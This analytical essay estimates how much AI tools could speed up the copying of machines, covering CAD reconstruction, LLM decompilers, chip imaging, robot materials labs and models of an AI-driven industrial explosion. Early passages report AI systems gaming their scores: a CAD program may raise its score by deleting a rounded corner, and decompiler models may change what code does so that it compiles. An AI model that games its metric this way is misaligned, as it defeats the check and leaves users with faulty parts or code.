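An IoU of 0.99 would rule out this error, but StepCAD reached 0.99 on only 15.3% of parts. CADENA rounds every coordinate to a grid whose spacing on this bracket would be about half a millimetre, more than twenty times the width of the bore's close-fit range. CADFather's number adjuster can get closer than the grid allows, but nobody has reported its errors in millimetres.

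Nehme and Ahmed state that their scores don't measure whether the program recovers a feature's original dimensions, constraints or purpose. They give the example of a rounded corner with the wrong radius, where the software may raise its score by removing the rounding. On the bracket, that would leave a sharp inside corner, where a loaded part tends to crack.

An engineer would correct most of these errors in a few minutes with a caliper and a catalogue of standard bolts, so the software is already a useful aid for a part like this.

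### Software in a device

Firmware is the program stored inside a device such as a drone or a washing machine. Programmers write it as source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates that into machine instructions. The compiler throws away the programmers' comments and most of the names they gave to variables and functions, and it often rearranges the steps to make the program faster.

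A copier who uses the same processor can copy the program file exactly and may not need to understand it. Understanding matters when the copier has to change the program or move it to a different processor. A decompiler helps by turning the machine instructions into something like source code. For example, it might show that the device writes 0 to one memory address whenever the number at another goes above 90, but it can't show that the first address controls a motor and the second holds the motor's temperature.

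Language models can suggest such names from the surrounding code and rewrite awkward output. Some work directly from machine instructions, while others clean up what a conventional decompiler produces. According to *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026), most still produce the whole answer in one pass, much as the earlier CAD systems did.

Researchers mainly check whether a compiler accepts the recovered code and whether the result passes the same tests as the original. The second check is harder, but it is only as good as the tests. The models' scores depend heavily on the material:

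- On HumanEval-Decompile, a set of short programming exercises, the best models of the LLM4Decompile family in 2024 recovered roughly 65% of the functions well enough to pass the tests. That was more than twice what Ghidra, a free conventional decompiler, managed.
- On DecompileBench, a 2025 collection of 23,400 functions from 130 real programs, language models wrote more readable code than conventional decompilers, but it behaved correctly only about half as often.

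Short exercises resemble the code that models see in training, which probably explains much of the difference. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) criticises the field's reliance on a few narrow benchmarks. As its title suggests, a model that has learned to write compilable code may fix a puzzling line by changing what the line does.

One remedy is to run the original and recovered functions on many different inputs, compare the outputs and return any mismatch to the model. A 2026 project did this with 120 functions. The method resembles CADENA's comparison of two solids, which covers the shapes completely, but it can miss differences on inputs nobody tried.

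A whole program is also much harder to recover than a single function. If each of a program's 200 functions has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 30,000. At 99.9% each, it is 82%. Firmware is harder still because it must respond to sensors and motors at the right moment, and testing one function on a desktop computer doesn't check that.

These scores predate the strongest models of autumn 2026. The same companies' models improved a lot at CAD in a few months, so they have probably improved at decompilation too, but published benchmarks don't yet show by how much.

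### The wiring of a chip

Photographing a chip layer by layer destroys it, but X-rays can show the layers without separating them. In 2017, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used X-rays from a particle accelerator to image the wiring inside a commercial Intel processor at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. By 2024 the institute had reached 4 nanometres, fine enough to show the smallest wires in current chips.

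Imaging a whole chip at the finest resolution is hard because each image covers a piece only a few micrometres across, which the researchers have to cut out of the chip. A chip of 100 square millimetres contains a million squares 10 micrometres on each side. At an hour per square, one instrument would need 114 years to image them all. Electron microscopes and layer-by-layer removal are therefore still the practical choice for whole chips.

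Software then has to trace the wires in the images and identify the logic gates, the small circuits that do the calculating. Designers build most digital chips from a library of a few hundred standard gates, so a program that has learned to recognise one example of a gate can find thousands more copies. The result is a netlist, which lists every gate and what it connects to.

In a chip with 10 million connections, software that gets 99.99% of them right still makes 1,000 mistakes. Some are easy to find. Every gate input needs a signal, so an input that connects to nothing must be an error. But if the software has swapped two wires, the result may look reasonable.

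Like a compiled program, the netlist lacks the names and divisions its designers used. *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (2026), a survey of two decades of this research, lists methods for recovering some of that structure, such as finding which wires together carry a single number. Chip makers rarely publish the wiring of their products, so outsiders have little to check the results against when they use these methods on a modern commercial chip.

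Even a perfect netlist is only the logical design. It doesn't include the contents of the chip's memory, and the images don't show how the factory made the layers.

### Materials and robot laboratories

To find a material's composition, a laboratory can fire electrons at a sample, which makes each element give off X-rays at characteristic energies. This method generally misses elements below about one part in a thousand. Blade alloys often contain much less boron than this, yet the boron affects how long they last, so anyone copying a blade also needs more sensitive instruments.

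X-ray diffraction shows how the atoms are arranged. X-rays leave a powdered sample at angles that depend on the spacing between atoms, and software compares the resulting pattern with those of known crystals.

Neither measurement gives the recipe, so autonomous laboratories search for it. The best known is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots weigh and mix powders, heat them and measure the product by diffraction. If the result is wrong, the software picks another recipe. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

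Leeman and colleagues disputed this in 2024, arguing that the automated analysis of the diffraction patterns was unreliable and that the work had discovered no new materials. Many of the claimed compounds had two metals arranged in a regular order. If the metals instead share the same positions at random, the diffraction pattern can look nearly the same, and the material may be one that chemists already knew.

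The A-Lab team published a correction in 2026. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the amended count is 36 compounds from 57 targets, with another four inconclusive. The correction also narrows "new" to mean new to the system that predicted the materials. It therefore leaves most of the team's claim about synthesis intact but considerably weakens its claim of discovery.

Much of the dispute would not affect a copier, which cares much less about novelty and can compare its attempts with the original material. The ambiguity in the patterns would still affect it, because a copy with the wrong atomic arrangement could pass an automated check.

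Automated laboratories have become fairly reliable at routine work. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), the A-Lab made 1,035 samples, of which 1,000 were usable. The robots failed to recover 26 as powder, and 9 gave poor diffraction results. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports worse results from a less automated project, where 8 of 24 samples stuck to their crucibles and experts still checked the software's analysis of the rest.

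Robots also don't make chemical reactions faster. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) reports that in a version of the A-Lab for air-sensitive materials, weighing, mixing and preparing a sample for measurement take an average of 76 minutes in total, while a heating cycle averages 21 hours. Two furnaces with six places each let the laboratory heat 12 samples at once, but only samples that need the same heating program can share a furnace.

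The A-Lab makes powders, which is very different from casting and heat-treating a turbine blade. A robot laboratory could probably have shortened the Soviet search for a substitute for Nimonic 80, at least the mixing and comparing of small samples, but it would still have had to keep samples under load for hundreds of hours to find out whether they crept.

### Results by stage

| Stage | Tool | Measured result | What stays unrecovered |
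|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Laser or CT scan, then a mesh | A few hundredths of a millimetre for a good laser scanner | Tolerances, assembly relations |
| Shape | CADFather, on clean meshes | Average IoU of 0.913 to 0.987 on three test sets | Exact dimensions, the purpose of each feature |
| Shape | GenCAD-3D, on 51 real scans | Average IoU of 0.513, with 8 failures | Much of the shape itself |
| Firmware | Language-model decompilers | About 65% of short exercises pass their tests, and real code works about half as often as with conventional tools | Original names and comments, proof that the whole program behaves the same |
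| Chip wiring | X-ray imaging | 4 nanometres, on pieces a few micrometres across | Memory contents, the production process |
| Materials | Diffraction with automated analysis | 36 of 40 A-Lab successes upheld, 4 inconclusive | Some atomic arrangements, the original heat treatment |
| Process | Robot laboratory | 1,000 usable samples out of 1,035 | How to cast, forge or machine a finished part |

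## How much AI could shorten the copying delay

AI speeds up some stages of copying much more than others. How much such uneven progress shortens a whole project is easy to calculate if the stages follow one another. If a stage takes d months and AI makes it s times faster, the stage now takes d/s months, and the new total is

T = d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + … + dₙ/sₙ

Suppose a copier needs 24 months from order to acceptance: 6 for shape, 6 for materials, 8 for the process stage (which includes tooling) and 4 for testing. Suppose also that AI makes the shape stage ten times faster and the others twice as fast. The stages would then take 0.6, 3, 4 and 2 months, or 9.6 in total.

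The project is 2.5 times faster, although the average speed-up, weighted by the length of each stage, is 4. The tenfold gain has a limited effect because it leaves almost no measuring time to save. Making the shape stage a hundred times faster instead of ten would save only another 16 days. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

The table varies the assumptions. The last column is for a copier with enough specimens to measure some while sawing up others, so work on shape and materials can start at the same time.

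| Speed-ups | Months, one stage after another | Months, shape and materials together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 18 |
| Shape 10 times, the rest 2 times | 9.6 | 9 |
| The same, but testing no faster | 11.6 | 11 |
| The same, but process no faster | 13.6 | 13 |
| Shape 10 times, the rest no faster | 18.6 | 18 |
| Testing no faster, the rest 10 times | 6 | 5.4 |

In the last column, faster measuring alone saves no time, because the copier still waits six months for the materials. A tenfold overall speedup would cut the 24 months to 2.4, but the tests alone would still take longer than that.

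Six months is probably too long for the shape stage, since Klimov's staff needed less than a month to draw a captured German jet engine. If the shape stage takes one month and the process stage 13, the same speed-ups give 11.6 months instead of 9.6.

The formula also treats each stage's speed-up as independent of the others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, argues that the gain from automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it, because every hand-off between a person and a machine adds work. If people check the work between stages, three two-week checks would add about 1.4 months, which is 6% of the original 24 months but 15% of the shortened 9.6 months.

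### Machines, materials and test time

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), makes the general argument that AI would change little. It models research as a set of tasks in which the slow ones limit overall progress. In its main example, a third of the research budget goes on things other than labour, such as machines, buildings and materials. Even if AI made all the machine tasks infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times faster. Removing a third of the work makes research 1.5 times faster, and spending the saved money on the remaining tasks makes it 1.5 times faster again. If AI improved only half of the machine tasks, because it can't replace a microscope or a particle accelerator, progress would be 1.44 times faster.

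Jones measures progress per dollar, though, while a copier in a hurry cares about months. The copier can spend the money it saves on more furnaces, but that won't make a 5,000-hour test finish any sooner.

The same model also allows very large gains. If an infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers now do, as well as the machine tasks, progress could be up to 4 times faster. If it took over 90% of them, progress could be up to 225 times faster. The model therefore implies small gains only if much of the work stays out of AI's reach. Jones expects this in fields that depend heavily on experiments, such as drug development, and much less in pure mathematics or software.

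*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) makes a similar distinction between software, which is developed almost entirely on a computer, and drugs and chips, which need physical tests. An AI can write, test and revise a program thousands of times without a physical test. Copying a weapon usually involves both kinds of work, so its firmware could be ready long before its engine.

Physical work takes time even when everybody knows what to do. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, report that Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think six to nine months is realistic for a new factory in China when money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a comparable project takes two years or more, which is as long as the entire illustrative copy takes. A four-month process stage is therefore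 plausible only if the copier already has a suitable building and most of the machines.

Spending more might shorten the delay somewhat, but the cost rises steeply. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note generally optimistic about fast growth, predicts that building factories in weeks would carry very large cost penalties and would probably be impossible without significant technological progress.

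Experience in drug discovery supports this. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes Capable, a company that set out to accelerate drug discovery with AI. He attributes its speed-up to an animal facility, experiment plans approved in advance, vets on standby and a faster laboratory, rather than to the AI. But if reorganising the laboratory saved the time, an AI that was good at reorganising laboratories would be very valuable.

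### Trials, prediction and coordination

Copiers spend much of the materials and process stages running trials, so choosing better trials should shorten those stages. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tests of software that chooses each experiment based on earlier results. The typical program needed a sixth as many experiments to reach a given result as the comparison method, which usually chose experiments at random.

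Competent metallurgists don't pick recipes at random, and the software had a smaller advantage over human experts in a simulated search for the best temperature, where it needed 10 trials and they needed 13 or 14. It did better on a chemical reaction with ten variables. Fifty chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best recipe within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found it. Heat-treating an unfamiliar alloy is more like the ten-variable problem, since the copier has to choose several temperatures, times and cooling rates at once.

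These results are measured in experiments, not days. Suppose a copier needs 150 trials, and each takes 21 hours in a furnace followed by 300 hours under load to check for creep. Run one at a time, the trials would take five and a half years. With equipment for 12 at once, the copier needs 13 rounds and finishes in just under six months. With equipment for 50, three rounds take 40 days, but the software has only two chances to learn from earlier results, so it will probably need more trials. More furnaces and test rigs therefore save a lot of time, but the total can't fall below the 321 hours that one round takes.

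Trials are only part of bringing a material into use. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) reports that automated laboratories have cut experimental cycles from months to days, but that a laboratory discovery typically takes 10 to 20 years to become a commercial product. A copier can skip some of those years, but it still has to learn to make the material in large quantities.

The formula leaves out failed tests, which better prediction could also prevent. Suppose each failure in the 24-month project makes the copier repeat half of the process stage and all of the testing, adding 8 months. Two failures would bring the total to 40 months, and software that prevented both would save 16 months without making any stage faster. If the stages also sped up as in the 9.6-month case, the project would take 9.6 months instead of 40, which is more than four times faster. Such failures are hard to predict, though,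 when the material is new to the copier.

Forethought makes the broadest case for better coordination. It expects that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold: roughly 2 times from more productive workers, 3 times from better-run organisations and 2 times from people moving into manual work. The threefold figure, which comes from the gap between the best firms and the average one, is the most relevant to copying, but it describes output rather than the time a project takes. Tupolev's program was also probably much better coordinated than an average firm, so an AI manager would have had less to improve there than at the American nuclear agency whose Fogbank plant opened a year late.

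In some past cases, such as the German Sten guns and the American LUCAS drone, much of the delay came before the engineering started. AI can draft a proposal quickly, but this kind of delay gets shorter only if the people in charge read the proposal and agree, or let the AI decide.

Nobody appears to have published a timed account of copying a complex machine from start to finish with current AI tools, so estimates of the speed-up are guesses. For a product close to what the copier's factories already make, such as a pump or a simple drone, it seems reasonable that AI could make the whole project two to three times faster, because the copier already has the machines and needs only short tests. A turbine blade is less promising, because the copier has to improve its yield over many production runs and test the blades for a long time. AI might still save years by reducing the number of failed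 attempts, and the time saved could matter more than the percentage speed-up.

### What a past copying time can prove

Past copying times put an upper limit on the delay, but they can't show how much AI will shorten it. The first Tu-4 flew 23 months after the order to copy the B-29. A team with better tools than those of the 1940s should be able to copy an equally complex product that fast. The Tu-4 doesn't rule out doing it in six months.

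A minimum delay would have to come from the work itself, such as a wear test that engineers can't safely make harsher. Even that minimum depends on what users will accept. The Soviet air force used copied jet engines that ran for only 25 hours between overhauls, and a buyer who accepts that doesn't need a long test.

"Better-equipped" has to mean more than having better software. A small company with an excellent scanner but without Tupolev's hundreds of suppliers is worse equipped than he was in most respects, so his 23 months don't show that it could copy as quickly. The limit also fails if the earlier copier had secret help. If North Korea's first Scuds flew on Soviet engines, their dates are weak evidence of how fast anyone can copy a Scud from a specimen.

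Past copying times are also a poor guide to how long more complex products would take to copy. The Tu-4's 23 months is not an upper limit for a modern stealth fighter, which has far more software and hotter engines. China's WS-10 engine took at least 23 years to go from the start of development to use in fighters. That suggests a better-equipped team could develop a similar engine in that time or less, but this limit is too loose to be useful.

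The same reasoning applies to production. Denain and Rivière found that American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. They conclude that such growth is physically achievable, but that cases like this don't show whether faster growth is possible. Their own forecasts for robots assume ordinary human engineers and managers, so they don't set an upper limit for an industry that AI directs.

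Forethought stretches this kind of evidence much further. It points out that fruit fly populations can double in days, and treats this as proof that complex self-copying systems can grow that fast. That is true of flies, but a fly builds itself at low temperature out of food, and nobody has shown that machines could make steel, motors and chips in a comparable way.

### Delay and growth rate

A copying delay affects growth differently from a slower rate of production. Suppose an industry doubles its output every T months, but can't start growing until engineers have spent D months copying a machine it needs. At any later date its output is smaller than it would otherwise have been by a factor of

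2^(D/T)

| Doubling time | After a 24-month delay | After 11.6 months | After 9.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The faster the industry could grow, the more production it loses to a given delay. Binder applies the same arithmetic to rival countries, noting that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the rival's production.

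However, the factor doesn't grow with time. An industry that starts 24 months late and then doubles every year has a quarter of the output it would have had after five years, and still a quarter after twenty, because it reaches every level 24 months later. Slower growth reduces output by a factor that keeps growing. If output doubles every 18 months instead of every 12, it is about 10 times smaller after ten years and about 100 times smaller after twenty.

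A delay slows the growth rate only if it recurs with every doubling. Construction time recurs because each doubling needs new factories. When Binder adds construction lags to his calculation, the doubling time rises from roughly a year but stays well under two. Most of the copying delay happens only once. After engineers have good drawings and a reliable process, they can send both to every new factory, though each factory still has to train its workers or set up its robots.

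Tasks that nobody can automate could be a more lasting obstacle. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) models an economy with "weak links", tasks that every product needs and that are hard to automate. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth in the simulation reaches only 2.5% by 2075, a rate at which output doubles about every 28 years. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, after machines have taken over the last of these tasks. The figures are preliminary and depend partly on a chatbot's estimates of which tasks firms automated in the past. Still, a weak link would reduce output far more than a single 24-month wait.

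The factors in the table probably overstate the effect of the copying delay, because they leave out what the builders could do while they wait. They could build factories and train workers, or buy the machine from someone who already makes it, as Russia did with the Shahed.

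## Whether an AI-directed buildout would need reverse engineering

Forecasts of an "industrial explosion", in which a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, include no time for reverse engineering. That makes sense only if the builders already know how to make everything they need.

### Where the one-year figure comes from

One of Forethought's two rough calculations compares the value manufacturers add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note has "billions", evidently by mistake). If they had made only new buildings and equipment, they would have doubled the stock in about two years. Forethought then supposes that AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to a year or less.

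The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as well as the best workers, would do six times as much work as that worker, so it would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. Anyone doubling the number of robots every year would need new factories, would pay more to build them quickly, and would have to recover their cost much sooner.

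These problems ease at a doubling time of about two years, because by then a robot has earned nearly five times its price. Forethought halves the two years again, assuming AI replaces the engineers and managers who may account for half of a robot's cost. It trusts this method less than the other, and it gives about a year in its main text but concludes with "a few years" in its appendix. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar payback calculation and gets less than six months, but it leaves out the time needed to build factories.

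Binder asks the question about 402 American industries at once. Official tables list what each industry buys from the others and what equipment it holds. From these he works out which mix of industries would grow fastest if it reinvested all its output, with robots and computer chips in place of workers and no new technology. For an economy with a single product, the calculation reduces to

g = (1 − a − d) / k

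Here g is the yearly growth rate, a is the share of output used up in production, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the value of equipment and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output. Suppose a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and services and 10 cents of replacements, and requires 70 cents of equipment and buildings. Then g is 0.57, and output doubles in 0.69/0.57, or about 1.2 years.

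Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run at the pace they could keep up in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. Both figures allow for poorer ores and construction delays, but they describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry, unlike today's. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* estimates that energy production, the slowest essential sector, would take roughly four years to double the first time and about half as long the second. Machinery output would double within months, because today's economy makes so little of it compared with what fast growth would need.

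### What the tables leave out

The tables show what an industry buys but not how it makes its products. The entries for turbine makers might include spending on nickel alloy, electricity and machine tools. A newcomer could buy everything on the list and still produce mostly unusable castings.

An AI that can do any human job doesn't fill this gap by itself. A brilliant engineer who joins a turbine company still needs its records and experienced staff, and one at a rival has access to neither. Binder and Forethought both assume that whoever builds can use today's methods.

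This is nearly true for the world as a whole, since somebody already uses each method, but it is less true for a single country. Binder's transition calculation keeps American trade at its present level, so all the extra output has to come from American factories. Those factories would have to make the additional units of everything the country now imports, including machines that no American firm makes. Even a breakdown into 402 industries is too coarse to show this, because a category such as semiconductor machinery combines machines that American firms make with lithography machines that only ASML makes.

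### Who has the methods

A car company that lets AI run its factories already has the drawings, the tooling and the suppliers, so it can build more factories without copying anyone. If it needs another company's method, it can license it, as China's railways did with high-speed trains, or buy the company. Buying the company may work better for know-how that is hard to write down, since firms tend to transfer such know-how to their subsidiaries and not to outsiders. A government can also order its own firms to help each other.

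Copying matters much more to a state whose rivals won't sell to it. Export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. China, in turn, banned the export of several technologies for processing rare earths and making magnets from them in December 2023. Robots' motors commonly use such magnets, so a Western buildout might have reason to reverse-engineer Chinese technology.

Binder argues that nobody could prevent an industrial explosion for long, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. That is plausible for labour and, in many countries, for raw materials, but less so for methods. A small country with willing suppliers could import its first robots and machine tools and use them to make more. A country under sanctions would have the difficulties Iran has had with engines, and it might also lack the best AI. Binder mentions that, days after Anthropic released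 Claude Fable 5, the US government briefly put export controls on it.

Relying on a single supplier for a machine is less of a problem if the supplier is friendly. The buyer can pay for more factories, and an AI that could work out how to copy the machine could presumably also help the supplier expand. A second supplier would be worthwhile if the first still couldn't grow fast enough, or if the buyer feared losing access to it.

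A buildout can also become large while still depending on outsiders. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) treats the number of robots and their independence as separate questions. It uses a ratio much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the ratio is below one, robots may do much of the factory work, but their numbers still depend on an industry that people organise. A builder who buys every precision gear from abroad could have millions of robots and still have a ratio below one. Whether that is a reason to copy the gear depends on how much the builder trusts the seller.

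### The F-1 engine

Sometimes a maker needs to reverse-engineer its own product, as the United States did with Fogbank. A milder example is the F-1, the engine that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket and last flew in 1973. Most of its drawings survived, contrary to a popular legend that NASA lost them, but they didn't include many of the adjustments that welders and machinists had made by hand, and no two engines were quite alike.

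In 2012 young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took an F-1 engine apart and scanned the pieces to make computer models. They also refurbished an original gas generator, the burner that drives the engine's pumps, and fired it in January 2013.

The engineers weren't trying to make an exact copy of the F-1. Two companies, Dynetics and Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne, used what the engineers learned to propose a new version, the F-1B. It would have had about the same thrust but far fewer parts, because modern manufacturing could avoid the huge amount of hand welding the original needed. NASA never ordered it. The case therefore gives no estimate of how long copying takes, but it shows that a team with the drawings, several specimens and access to some of the retired builders still preferred a new design.

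### When a new design is faster than a copy

A designer can choose production methods that the factory already knows. A copier has to learn the original maker's methods but can be more confident that the product will work. Suppose a country needs a pump that it can't import, and the original has a casting that local foundries don't know how to make. Assume, using invented figures, that each round of tests and repairs takes three months, and that the copy has a 75% chance of passing each round, compared with 50% for a new design.

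| Average months needed | Exact copy | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing or designing | 2 | 5 |
| Learning to make it | 10 | 4 |
| Testing and repairs | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 15 |
| Total if AI does the drawing or designing ten times faster | 14.2 | 10.5 |

AI helps the designer more than the copier because the designer had more of the work that AI speeds up. But if the new design had only a one-in-four chance of passing each round of testing, testing would take twelve months on average and the total would be 16.5 months even with AI, so copying would be faster.

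Copying is also better when the product must fit existing equipment, or when a regulator accepts the original's test results, as with generic drugs. Exact copying let hundreds of Tu-4 suppliers work at once without waiting for one another's changes. Redesign is more attractive when one material or process causes most of the trouble. Soviet engineers put an engine from their own line into the Tu-4 and modified the Nene after trouble with its metals.

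An AI-directed buildout would have further reasons to change designs, because existing factories suit human workers and low interest rates. Robots don't need offices or driver's cabs, and they would make labour cheap compared with equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery. With robots as workers, the 1947 mill would be more economical.

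Binder therefore includes American production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as options in his calculation for 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare. Together with other changes, this cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months. Fast growth also makes durable equipment much less worthwhile. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so most of the machine's output would come when the economy was too large for it to matter much. A cheaper machine that wore out in ten years would be nearly as useful, so difficulty making parts last would be less of a problem for anyone copying the machine.

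Binder warns that these estimates are uncertain. The figures for how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made came from the AI model Claude, not from measurements. The old methods also have the F-1's problem on a larger scale. The 1947 tables list what a steel mill bought, but the people who ran it are gone, and their methods survive only in part, in books and in older plants that still operate. Still, a state that can't buy the newest equipment would probably find a simple old mill easier to reproduce than a modern one.

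### What copying costs with the owner's help

Even a willing owner has to spend time and money teaching. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the value of the resources that firms used to get a manufacturing technology working in another country. Later writers usually quote an average of 19% of total project cost across his 26 projects, with a range from 2% to 59%. At that average, $95 million of the cost of a $500 million plant would go to passing on know-how.

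Spending more can shorten the work. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* used data on twenty plants that firms set up abroad with American technology, and found that faster projects cost more. The extra cost of speed was higher for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially. A buildout with proven methods would avoid the added expense of new technology, but its size would probably still make speed more expensive.

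Ford's wartime bomber factory at Willow Run, in Michigan, is a good test of cooperation under government direction. Ford built the B-24 there with help from its designer, Consolidated Aircraft. But Consolidated's drawings didn't suit mass production, so Ford's engineers made thousands of new ones. Ford broke ground in April 1941, finished its first complete bomber in the autumn of 1942 and was making more than 400 a month by the spring of 1944. Building the factory and the first bomber took about a year and a half, not much less than the Tu-4's 23 months to first flight. Reaching full output took about as long again.

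Moving chipmaking to a new site is slow even within one company. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building a factory in Arizona in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying that it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. High-volume production began in late 2024 after all, more than three years after construction started, using a process that TSMC's Taiwanese factories had run since 2022. TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which uses older processes, took about 32 months to go from the start of construction in April 2022 to volume production in December 2024.

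TSMC spent none of this time on reverse engineering, because it had every document and could send the people who did the work. Permits, construction and a shortage of local workers took up some of the time, and robots might relieve the shortage. If AI ran the first factory, much of the know-how would be in software and records that it could send to the next factory immediately. Engineers or robots would still have to install each machine and adjust it individually, because two machines of the same model rarely behave identically. Teece's figures probably overstate the cost of an AI-run transfer, but nobody has measured one.

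### Limits that have nothing to do with designs

Critics of fast growth can accept everything above and still doubt the one-year figure. Denain and Rivière found that if demand for robots suddenly soared, the first parts to run out would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire output of these gears, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025.

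Several companies already know how to make reducers, so the problem is capacity. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, and they consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030. They also note that the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, despite massive government funding.

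Construction time slows growth too, though less than one might expect. If new equipment starts producing only L years after the builders pay for it, the growth rate becomes

g = r × e^(−gL)

where r is the rate without any delay. With r at 0.8, output doubles in about ten months without a delay, in 1.4 years with a one-year delay and in 2.9 years with a five-year delay. The delay that matters is roughly half the construction time, because builders pay for materials gradually, so a factory that takes two years to build counts as a one-year delay. Long delays therefore don't prevent fast growth if investors start enough projects early. A mining company that expects demand to double every year, and needs three years to open a mine, has to plan now for eight times today's demand.

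Planning that far ahead is harder when a few specialised firms control the supply. One reader of Binder's series expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times. He admitted that he hadn't studied chipmaking in detail and that one of his broader categories could conceal an obstacle.

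Raw materials worry him less. He estimates that growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil, and that switching to electricity would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would require mining about as much again, from poorer ores. But he expects this to slow growth only slightly, partly because aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

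Binder also says that if machines could do nineteen of every twenty tasks, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people would move to the remaining task. This works if most people can learn that task quickly, but it works badly for a task like polishing mirrors for lithography machines, which takes years to learn and which few people can teach.

Binder's calculations also barely cover what people will choose to do. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on an online forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Owners might prefer to consume more of the output, and governments might refuse permits for the factories. Binder expects competition between countries to overcome such reluctance. If he is right, the countries in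 the greatest hurry may also be the least willing to sell each other machines, and some would then have to copy the machines they couldn't buy.
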